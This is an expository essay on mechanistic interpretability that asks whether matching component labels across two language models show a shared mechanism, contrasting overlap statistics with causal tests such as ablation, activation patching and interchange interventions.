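# Do two models share a mechanism? What matching component labels show and what interventions show

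## Components, labels and interventions: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. In a typical study, researchers take one language model and one narrow task, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and search for the parts the model needs for that task. Researchers who have results for two models naturally compare them, and often claim that both models work the same way.

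Suppose a search on model A returns a short list of components with "MLP 20" near the top. MLP 20 is the multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network, in layer 20. The same search on model B also returns MLP 20, and a paper then reports that A and B share a mechanism for recalling where landmarks are. The only evidence for this claim is that the two lists have an entry in common. Each search involved experiments on one model, and no experiment tested the two models together.

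Inferences of this kind are common. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares tasks within each model, treats structural overlap as "established evidence of shared computation". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reasoned from small models to large ones. Many of their measurements changed smoothly with model size, and they argued that the simplest explanation was that the mechanisms were the same, but they rated their evidence for the main claim in large models as correlational.

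### How a transformer's parts connect

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps for every token position. Each layer then contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP, which works on a single position at a time. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every head and every MLP reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in. Leaving out normalisation, one layer does this to a stream x:

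x′ = x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + …
x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each possible next token.

Because each component adds its output to the stream, that output stays there unless a later component cancels it. Layer 20 can therefore directly read what layer 3 wrote. The stream also has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, so a component can write to different subspaces for different later components, and two components can share the stream without interacting. What a block computes is therefore distinct from its routing, which is the set of later components that read its output and what they use it for. In mixture-of-experts models, "routing" instead means choosing which sub-network handles an input.

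*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents a model as a graph. The nodes are components, usually heads and MLPs, though a researcher can also choose single neurons or split each node by token position. An edge joins two nodes when the output of one can reach the other through the residual stream, so edges can connect layers that are far apart. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. To find one, researchers choose a behaviour, a metric and a level of detail, then remove every edge that barely affects the metric. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should exceed 17, the paper's automated search kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

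Many searches score only the nodes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) select the top-scoring few per cent of heads and MLP blocks, and those nodes determine the edges. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the nodes but as much as 41% of a circuit, so an entry like "MLP 20" is not unusual. Li and Subramani also found that two search methods return rather different lists for the same task. A node list also leaves out the connections between nodes. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found pairs of alternative circuits for one task, within single models, that shared 64% of their nodes but only 4% of their edges.

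### Names for positions and names for functions

"MLP 20" is a position label. It gives the component's place in the architecture, which is known before anyone runs the model. "Name Mover Head" is a function label, so applying it requires evidence of what the head does.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues coined that label in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. They disrupted the direct path from each head to the output and found that three heads, with the position labels 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head), contributed most to the right answer. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this by passing names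 through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Other function labels rest on less evidence. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They acknowledge that their earlier definition was vague. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses only prefix matching. About 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98, so the number of "induction heads" depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) assigns labels purely from the shape of the attention matrix. Its most common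 label, "arrowhead", is for heads that concentrate their attention on the start of the text. It covers 69% of head-and-prompt pairs in GPT-2, so finding an arrowhead in two models provides almost no information. The rarer labels would be more informative, but they are less stable. A head outside the arrowhead group keeps its usual label on only 64–74% of prompts.

Even a well-supported function label describes only the component's own output, not how later components use it. Wang and colleagues found induction heads, which are named for continuing repeated sequences, in their circuit. Instead of using the induction heads' output to continue a sequence, later heads used it as a signal that the subject's name had occurred twice and as a pointer to its first occurrence.

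Position labels have a different weakness. Layer numbers carry some information because layers run in order, but layer 20 of 24 and layer 20 of 80 are at very different relative depths. Head numbers within a layer mean nothing across separately trained models. The model adds the heads' outputs together, so, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) puts it, "their order is irrelevant". Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list reordering the heads among several changes that leave a model's function exactly as it was. One can shuffle the heads in a layer, shuffle the neurons in an MLP, or rotate the whole residual stream, as long as the neighbouring weights change to match. If "layer 20, head 3" matters in two independently trained models, the shared head number is a coincidence, so researchers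 have to align the models before comparing them head by head.

Head numbers do correspond between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights without reordering the heads. Head 3 of the fine-tuned model is head 3 of the base model after further training. That training may still have changed what the head does or how later components use its output.

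### Ablation, patching and interchange interventions on one prompt

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as a running example. For this prompt, we can ask what MLP 20 contributes to the answer "Rome".

Ablation is the crudest test. It replaces MLP 20's output with zeros, lets the later layers run as usual, and measures how far the logit for "Rome" falls. A large fall shows that the model needed something from MLP 20 but doesn't show what that was. The prompt is in English, names a landmark, and states a fact about a location, and as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, ablation disturbs the model if the component matters for any of these. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an earlier one's average output, so Wang and colleagues substitute a mean over reference prompts. A small fall can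 also understate a component's role. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads, other heads that had been doing little took over their function.

Activation patching replaces the output with one from another run:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of MLP 20.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite MLP 20's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the normal run.
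4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", MLP 20 carries something that differs between the two prompts. Patching cannot detect components that handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that a place name should come next. The results also depend on the direction of the patch. Copying from a good run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into a good one tests whether the component is necessary. If an output requires both of two components, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the output. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Two searches that patch in opposite directions can therefore list different components for the same mechanism.

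Heimersheim and Nanda use "interchange intervention" as another name for patching. In the narrower sense, which goes back to work such as Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the researcher first states a hypothesis about what the component holds, derives the output that should follow, and only then patches. Lengthen the prompt to "The Colosseum is in the city of", and patch in MLP 20's output from "The Louvre is in the country of". The two prompts now differ in two respects, and each hypothesis predicts its own answer:

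| What MLP 20 passes on | Predicted answer after the patch |
| --- | --- |
| Which landmark the prompt names | Paris |
| Whether the prompt asks for a city or a country | Italy |
| The finished answer | France |
| Neither landmark, question nor answer | Rome |

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of interventions on which the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output.

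### From one model to two

Each of these experiments is on a single model, and patching a model gives causal evidence about that model. The conclusion that models A and B share a mechanism comes from comparing their lists of labels, with no further experiment. That comparison is observational, even though causal methods produced both lists.

On the landmark prompts, two models could use the same component for different computations. Suppose MLP 20 in model A passes on the finished answer, while MLP 20 in model B passes on the identity of the landmark and a later layer looks up the city. Patching from "The Louvre is in" pushes both models from "Rome" towards "Paris", so both searches return MLP 20. The crossed city-and-country prompts distinguish the models, because A should then answer "France" and B "Paris". Running that matched intervention on both models and comparing their responses would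 be a causal comparison.

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves the same point for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to one of K expert sub-networks. It constructs two models with identical outputs and identical routing choices on every ordinary input. The experts compute the answer in the first model, while in the second a shared path computes it and the experts output nothing. If a researcher forces the router to pick a different expert, the first model's answer changes to match, but the second model's does not change. If the forced expert is chosen at random, the second model gives the answer associated with that expert only 1/K of the time.

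Labels can also differ when the function is similar. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compared two operations that one model uses to bind objects to boxes. The two circuits had little overlap in one group of heads, yet patching that group's activations from one operation into the other worked better than patching any other group. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) got a related result with circuits for different tasks that shared few neurons, and concludes that component identity and functional compatibility are "distinct empirical questions". Neither experiment compares two models, but the same reasoning applies, so mismatched labels don't prove that two models use different mechanisms.

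### Three meanings of "the same"

Two models have the same input-output behaviour if they give the same answers to the same inputs. They have the same algorithm if they reach those answers through the same intermediate steps, and the same implementation if corresponding components, wired together in the same way, carry out those steps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trace the algorithmic level to David Marr's work on vision, where it sits between observable behaviour and low-level detail.

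Two networks can behave identically but use different algorithms. For example, one network might add x and y first and then z, while another adds y and z first and then x. Both turn (1, 2, 3) into 6. Geiger, Lu and colleagues test for the first algorithm by patching the supposed x + y from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), which should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But patching the second network's intermediate sum in the same way gives 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. A patch from (4, 5, 9) distinguishes them, because the first network gives 12 and the second gives 15. Their criterion requires agreement on every pair of inputs, since a single pair can fail to distinguish two algorithms.

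In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built all three levels deliberately. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Sun and Toneva also cite earlier work on trained models, in which GPT-2 small and medium solved indirect object identification with one circuit and the Pythia family with another.

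A sensible definition of "same implementation" ignores the rearrangements that Li and Shen list. If it required identical weights, a model would count as different from a copy of itself with the heads shuffled. "Same algorithm" is harder to define. It is unclear, for example, whether sorting in ascending order is a different algorithm from sorting in descending order. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation captures the intuitive notion, partly because people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. Papers that report a shared mechanism usually mean a shared algorithm, so they need to state how finely they distinguish algorithms before any experiment can support the claim.

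## How the same block can serve different computations: constructed examples

What a block does for a model depends on the components around it. Suppose two models each have a block at the same position, which reads x from the residual stream and adds m = f(x) back in. The models can use this block differently in four ways:

- The block receives different inputs, so x differs.
- The block writes different content for the same input, so f differs.
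- Different later components read m.
- The same later component reads m in both models, but for a different purpose.

Fine-tuning could change a block's inputs. Suppose MLP 20 turns any city it receives into that city's country, and in the base model earlier heads send it the city of the landmark in the prompt. Fine-tuning then changes those heads so that they send it the user's home city. MLP 20's weights are unchanged, but it now helps answer a different question. Two blocks could also write different content from the same input. For example, both might receive the landmark, but one writes its city and the other writes its country. A researcher could find either difference by recording the block's inputs and outputs. Those recordings may show nothing about which components read the block's output or what they use it for.

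*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) uses the distributive law to illustrate how different operations can use the same input. One model computes x·(y + z), which uses x in one multiplication. The other computes x·y + x·z, which uses it in two. If a researcher can only set the three inputs and see the final output, the two models always agree, because setting x changes every use of x at once. To distinguish them, the researcher has to change x on one connection only. If x = 2, y = z = 1, and the researcher sends 3 instead of 2 to the multiplication that involves y, the first model gives 3·(1 + 1) = 6 and the second gives 3·1 + 2·1 = 5.

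Patching a block's output in a transformer resembles setting x, since every later component receives the patched value. Disrupting the path from one head to the output, as Wang and colleagues did to find the Name Mover Heads, is closer to changing one connection. Orujlu and colleagues prove that when the connections are hidden, interventions on node values aren't enough to determine what an intervention on a connection will do. They also simulated two retinas. In one, they blocked 40% of the synapses from photoreceptors to the next layer of cells and strengthened the rest to compensate. Fixing one photoreceptor's voltage had similar effects in both retinas (the responses were an average distance of 0.044 apart), while setting every working synapse to the same test strength had less similar effects (0.131). They tested only two random patches of retina, so the simulation is weaker evidence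 than the proof.

An attention head can use the same input for different purposes. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of study notes on the framework of Elhage and colleagues, distinguishes two ways an earlier component's output can affect a later head: it can change where the head attends, or it can be the content the head passes on. Suppose a head in layer 21 reads MLP 20's output in both models. In model A, that output makes the head attend to the landmark, where it copies something that another component wrote. In model B, the head attends to the landmark regardless of MLP 20's output and copies that output. Cutting the connection between MLP 20 and the head would damage both models, so even an ablation this specific may fail to distinguish them.

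### Two models that add a and b

Two toy models can give the same results on many tests even though they use the same block differently. Each model takes a number a (1, 2 or 3) and a number b, and outputs a + b. Each has a block M that outputs m = a. A second copy of a bypasses M, as it could in a residual stream.

P: output = m + b
R: output = b + a·[m > 0]

The bracket [m > 0] equals 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. P adds m to b. R adds the copy of a that bypassed M, and uses m only as a switch. The switch is on for every normal input, because m is never below 1. Here is what each model outputs for a = 1 and b = 2:

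| Test | P | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal run (m = 1 in both) | 3 | 3 |
| Zero ablation: set m to 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy m from the other model on the same input | 3 | 3 |
| Mean ablation: set m to its average, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Insert m from an input with a = 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Keep m, but change the copy of a that bypasses M to 3 | 3 | 5 |

A researcher who stopped before mean ablation would find that the two models have the same position label, the same function label ("outputs a"), identical activations in M, identical outputs and identical damage from zero ablation. All of these match for every a and b, so testing more inputs wouldn't distinguish the models. Copying m from one model to the other on the same input wouldn't either, because it replaces m with the same value.

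*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, helps explain why zero and mean ablation give different results. It splits a head's output into its average over some reference data and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the toy models, the average of m is 2 and the variation is a − 2. P needs the variation to get the right answer, but R only needs m to be positive, so the average is enough.

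But mean ablation isn't the better test in general. In P it changes the output by +1 when a = 1, by 0 when a = 2 and by −1 when a = 3, so averaging the signed changes would show no effect. It also can't distinguish R from a third model, Q, which has the same block M but outputs a + b without reading m. Zero ablation does distinguish them, because Q still outputs 3 while R's output falls to 2. Li and Subramani describe optimal ablation, which replaces an output with whatever constant minimises the model's loss. Any positive constant gives perfect answers in R, so M would appear dispensable under optimal ablation even though R fails without a positive m.

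How often zero and mean ablation disagree varies across real language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both to the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena. The resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. GPT-2's average activations are often far from zero, whereas those of the models with high correlations are very close to it. In those models, mean ablation is nearly the same intervention as zero ablation, so agreement between the two adds little evidence. Inserting values from other inputs would be more informative.

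*Beyond Importance* (2026) makes that comparison on factual recall in GPT-2 small. It measures how sensitive the model is to replacing a component's output with the output from another prompt, then subtracts the model's sensitivity to deleting the output. If the difference is positive, it classifies the component as a content carrier. Across 500 prompt pairs, the MLP in layer 0 ranked first under swaps and under both kinds of deletion, zero ablation and mean ablation. The two groups of components that the paper focuses on were classified as content carriers with either kind of deletion.

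This agreement holds in GPT-2, but P suggests that other models could lack it. The average squared change in P's output is 4/3 when m comes from a random input, 2/3 under mean ablation and 14/3 under zero ablation. On that scale, M would count as a content carrier if we compared the random-input result with mean ablation, but not if we compared it with zero ablation.

The replacement value matters even more when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else, which is how they usually measure faithfulness. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing the components found by the paper's method with zeros, means or values resampled from other inputs gave results within seven percentage points of each other. Keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases when everything else was set to zero, but in 3% when everything else was resampled. Zeros give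 a higher score partly because they also remove the components that make the predicted token less likely. Two models' faithfulness scores are therefore hard to compare unless both studies used the same replacement.

### Two routed models with the same outputs and route labels

Training can produce different algorithms behind similar parts, as it does in small networks trained on modular addition, so the effect is not limited to hand-made models like P and R. It also doesn't depend on a convenient choice of formula. The two mixture-of-experts models described earlier, from *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, can be built for any finite set of operations whose outputs can be added as vectors. Given operations F₁ to F_K, each model receives a state S and a request I and should return F_I(S). It adds the outputs of the shared path and the selected expert.

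The paper's Proposition 5 concerns the model whose experts compute nothing. The proof runs as follows:

1. Let the shared path receive both S and I and return F_I(S). Let every expert return zero, and let the router always select expert I.
2. In a normal run the output is F_I(S) + 0, which is correct, and the router has selected the expert whose label matches the request.
3. Now force the router to select expert J, leaving the request unchanged. The shared path still returns F_I(S) and expert J adds zero, so the output doesn't change.
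4. If expert J really performed operation J, the output would be F_J(S). The forced run matches this only when F_I(S) = F_J(S), so its fidelity is the probability that those two values coincide.
5. Choose J uniformly at random, independently of I and S, and suppose that the K operations give K different results at every state tested. They then coincide only when J = I, which has probability 1/K.

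The proposition needs only this one model. For contrast, the proof adds a second model whose shared path returns zero and whose expert i returns F_i(S), so its fidelity is 1.

The figure 1/K depends on both assumptions in step 5. If the forced expert tended to match the request, the first model would score higher even though its experts did nothing more. The score also rises when two operations happen to give the same result. The paper's experiments use four operations on the numbers 0 to 30, with wraparound: add 1, add 7, double, and triple then add 5. Starting from 1, adding 1 and doubling both give 2, and there are four other such coincidences. A model that never responds to forcing therefore scores 67/248, or about 0.27, when states, requests and forced experts are all uniform.

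The two routed models are also easier to distinguish than P and R. Their outputs and route labels match, but the experts' activations are zeros in one model and answers in the other, and ablating the selected expert would break only the second model. The proposition therefore refutes only inferences that rely on route labels and correct outputs. P and R are the better counterexample to inferences that also use activations.

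The paper examines the effects of ordinary training using four-layer transformers trained on the four operations. All layers share one bank of four experts. One group of models was trained without routing supervision. A second was trained to route each operation to its labelled expert. A third was also trained to give the right answer when forced to use a particular expert. The table shows averages over three training runs, except for label agreement without supervision, which is shown as a range under the best matching of experts to operations.

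| Training | Label agreement | Fidelity, expert forced in all four layers | Fidelity, expert forced in one layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No route supervision | 0.33–0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Route supervision | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Route and intervention supervision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With plenty of data, correct labels came with real control over the answer, even in models that never trained on forced routes. With only 64 training sequences, route-supervised models still had label agreement of 1, but their forced-route fidelity was 0.37. Label agreement was perfect in both cases, so it did not distinguish them.

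In the single-layer column, forcing an expert mostly left fidelity near 0.27, the score of an unresponsive model. So "this expert doubles the number" is not a good description of what the expert does in any one layer. The four calls perform the operation together, though the paper adds that individual experts may still perform some useful part of it.

Interventions can also support the labels given to experts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii (2026) labelled the experts of a language model designed to keep each expert very simple, then tested the labels. Steering the model towards an expert labelled "temporal" raised the probability of time-related words by 321% (the median over 44 prompts), and suppressing a "geographic" expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. We would expect both effects if the labels were right, and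 the routed model with empty experts would show neither.

### When has one tested enough?

One well-chosen intervention distinguishes P from R, but a researcher usually doesn't have the formulas and has to decide which interventions to run and when to stop. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) solve this problem when the researcher can specify every causal model that might describe the system.

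They first prove that observation alone can't show which of two candidate models is correct if both fit all the data. Any method that uses only the data must return the same guess (or the same distribution of guesses) whichever candidate is correct. Its errors against the two candidates therefore add up to at least the rate at which they disagree, so its error against one of them is at least half that rate. For example, with a = 1 and allowed interventions that set m to 0, 2 or 3, P and R disagree on two of the three interventions, so any purely observational method has an expected error of at least one third against one of them. More data can't lower this bound if normal inputs never produce the situations in which the candidates differ.

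Their procedure has four steps:

1. Start with all the candidates that fit the observations.
2. Find an allowed intervention on which two remaining candidates predict different outputs. By default this is the cheapest one, where cost measures how far the intervention departs from the observed situation.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
4. Stop when no allowed intervention within a chosen cost limit separates any two remaining candidates.

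If the true model was among the candidates, it is still there at the end, because it never makes a wrong prediction. The remaining candidates all agree with one another, and so with the true model, on every intervention within the cost limit. The researcher doesn't have to run most of these interventions on the system, only check that the remaining candidates agree on them, which doesn't require knowing the true model. Khanzadeh and colleagues stress that this check has to include all the remaining candidates, and that checking a sample of them doesn't give a certificate. The check also doesn't cover interventions beyond the cost limit.

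The number of interventions is at most one less than the number of candidates. If each intervention gives a yes-or-no answer and the candidates fall into C groups that behave differently within the limit, any correct method needs at least log₂ C (rounded up) interventions in the worst case. If P and R are the only candidates, a single mean ablation at a = 1 distinguishes them, because one outputs 4 and the other outputs 3.

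Finding the right intervention can be much harder than running it. Deciding whether an intervention within a given resource limit can separate two candidates is NP-complete, even when every variable is binary and depends on at most two others. The problem becomes tractable if each intervention changes only a few variables, because the researcher can then list every possible intervention. The number of candidates can also grow exponentially with the number of situations the data don't cover, so the procedure represents them as constraints instead of listing them.

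Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The network must report whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network can succeed by reading either shape or colour. Standard image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out ones. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of the edits, the same rate as a rule based only on colour.

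The researchers then audited 18 purpose-built networks, in which a single unit represents each digit. With a moderate resource limit, the procedure produced a certificate after an average of 13.6 edits per image. In total, it used about an eighth of the resources that random edits used with the same stopping rule. Whenever the network's true model was among the candidates, the certificate was correct on every allowed intervention, in all 1,728 runs.

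The guarantee fails without warning when the true model is missing from the list. In three of the networks, the part that chose between left and right read the pointer through a separate encoder and bypassed the unit that every candidate used. Setting that unit directly had no effect on the output. But every candidate predicted the same result for that intervention, so trying it would not have helped the procedure choose between them. When the researchers allowed interventions on the unit and raised the cost limit, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate.

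Model Q gives a small example of the same failure. Suppose the system is Q, but the candidates are P and R. Mean ablation gives 3, which eliminates P, so the procedure accepts R. Zero ablation would show that R is also wrong, because Q gives 3 and R predicts 2. The procedure never runs zero ablation because P and R both predict 2, so the test can't distinguish them.

After obtaining a certificate, a researcher can test whether it is false by running random interventions, including ones on which the candidates agree. Twenty such interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. If the remaining candidates are wrong on 5% of interventions, about 60 random interventions give a 95% chance of detecting the error.

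In principle, the method extends to two trained networks by auditing each and comparing the surviving candidates. If the survivors of both audits agree on every intervention within the limit, the networks also agree on those interventions. This requires a list of candidates that includes the correct explanation of each network, and a way to match the internal variables of one network with those of the other. Nobody has such a list for language models, and more than one explanation can fit even a single network.

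Without a list, a researcher can still estimate how often two systems agree under randomly chosen interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for such estimates that remain valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, only about 100 model runs were needed to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the normal behaviour on average. A three-head circuit passed the same test after 110 runs, so passing it doesn't show which circuit is the better explanation.

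The result also depends heavily on which interventions the researcher samples. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a pruned version of it by swapping internal values between inputs. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two models agreed 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, they agreed 69% of the time.

Asiaee recommends comparing two explanations on the same sampled inputs and interventions, and the same design would work for two models. If a researcher compared P and R this way using only zero ablations, the models would agree every time, and further samples would only increase confidence in that agreement. If the researcher instead replaced m with its value from a random input, the models would disagree on two thirds of the samples.

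## What overlap between component lists shows

If a researcher listed the components that matter in P and in R, both lists would contain the block M. The lists would match perfectly, even though the two models use M differently. Lists from real models are longer and usually match only in part, so researchers summarise the match with a number. The usual choice is the Jaccard index, which some papers call intersection over union. It divides the number of components on both lists by the number on at least one:

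J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap coefficient divides by the length of the shorter list instead:

OC(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Suppose model A's circuit has 10 components, model B's has 20, and 8 components appear in both. The two lists contain 22 different components, so the Jaccard index is 8/22, or about 0.36, while the overlap coefficient is 8/10, or 0.8. A paper could report either number. With lists of these lengths, the Jaccard index can't exceed 0.5, even if B's circuit contains all of A's. The overlap coefficient has the opposite problem, because a list of every component in the model would score 1 against any other list.

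Neither number means much without a baseline. Two lists of lengths a and b drawn at random from N components share ab/N components on average. In a model with 100 components, random lists of 10 and 20 share 2 on average, so sharing 8 is four times what we'd expect by chance. In a model with 25 components, random lists of the same lengths share 8 on average, so the same overlap is no evidence that the lists are related.

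Random lists are also a weak baseline, because circuit searches don't choose components at random. If a search tends to select certain components whatever the task, its lists will overlap far more than random ones, for reasons unrelated to how the models do the task. A better baseline is the overlap between lists for largely unrelated tasks.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani measured this baseline on six tasks in five models. The tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The models are Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. They compared tasks within each model but did not compare models with each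 other.

They built each task's circuit as follows:

1. Take 1,000 prompts, and pair each with a corrupted prompt that has a different answer.
2. For each pair, estimate how much patching each component would change the log-probability of the correct answer.
3. Keep the top 10% of components for that pair.
4. Put a component in the task's circuit if it made the top 10% for at least half of the pairs.

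Patching every component separately would be slow, so step 2 uses an approximation. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference in a component's output between the two prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in that output. It averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) also multiplies the difference by a gradient, but computes the gradient by modified rules. Li and Subramani ran both methods twice, once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the nodes and once with individual MLP neurons.

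| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of one prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average Jaccard index between different tasks | 0.56 | about 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.12 |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

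Ablating the component circuit for one task hurts accuracy on that task only slightly more than ablating the circuit for a different task. With EAP-IG, the average difference is 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 points under mean ablation. The components in these circuits therefore matter for nearly everything the model does. The circuits still look good by the usual standards, because they recur from prompt to prompt and, for most tasks, ablating them does more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

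The two methods also produce different circuits. For the same task in the same model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits have an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks therefore overlap more (0.56) than circuits for one task from two methods. If one paper lists model A's components using EAP-IG and another lists model B's using RelP, we should expect low overlap even if A and B are the same model.

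The measured overlap also depends on the rule for combining prompts. With RelP, the average overlap between tasks falls from about 0.38 to nearly zero if a component has to rank in the top 10% for every prompt instead of half of them.

Large MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, and its EAP-IG circuits contain 22 to 25 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. Two lists of 23 drawn at random from the 26 blocks would share about 20, and the real circuits share 19 to 21 on average. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logical expressions and indirect object identification contain the same components (a Jaccard index of 1). This probably doesn't mean that the models evaluate "true and (false or true)" by the same mechanism they use to work out who received a drink.

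Llama 3.2 3B has more heads, but the pattern is similar. Seventeen of its components are in all six EAP-IG circuits, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of these heads directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which is a common way for a head to do very little. Another attends to whatever the task is about: digits in addition, truth values in logic, names in indirect object identification. A function label based on any one of these tasks would seem sensible but would be too narrow for this head.

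At the same settings, the addition circuit of Llama 3.2 3B has about 57 components and that of its instruction-tuned version has about 60. Each includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Two random lists of these lengths, drawn from the model's 700 components, would have a Jaccard index of about 0.04. If both lists include every MLP block and only the heads are random, the index is about 0.34. An overlap of 0.34 between the two circuits would therefore look like strong evidence of a shared mechanism when compared with 0.04, but the MLP blocks would account for all of it. This is why Li and Subramani match their random controls by component type as well as by number.

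Li and Subramani's results show that overlap alone isn't enough to establish that two tasks use the same algorithm. Even addition and science questions share many components, and tasks may share a component because every task needs it for some mundane reason. Li and Subramani cite three earlier studies that found shared components in related tasks and treated them as evidence of a shared algorithm. In one of these, indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects had 78% of their attention heads in common in GPT-2 Medium. The results don't rule out a shared algorithm. A model might well learn one general operation for looking things up in a prompt and use it for many tasks, and Li and Subramani allow that such reuse could help models generalise.

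### How far should overlap move an opinion?

We can treat overlap as evidence in the ordinary Bayesian way. Let "same" be the hypothesis that two models share a mechanism and "different" the hypothesis that they don't. Then

posterior odds of "same" = prior odds × P(overlap | same) / P(overlap | different)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often we would see this much overlap if the models shared a mechanism than if they didn't. The figures below are invented, and both rows start from a prior probability of 0.5.

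| Evidence | Probability if same | Probability if different | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability of "same" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The component lists overlap | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| The models respond alike to a matched intervention | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45/0.80 ≈ 0.56. Models that share a mechanism would produce each result 90% of the time, so the two kinds of evidence differ only in how often models with different mechanisms would produce the same result. A paper that reports an overlap without a baseline omits this rate.

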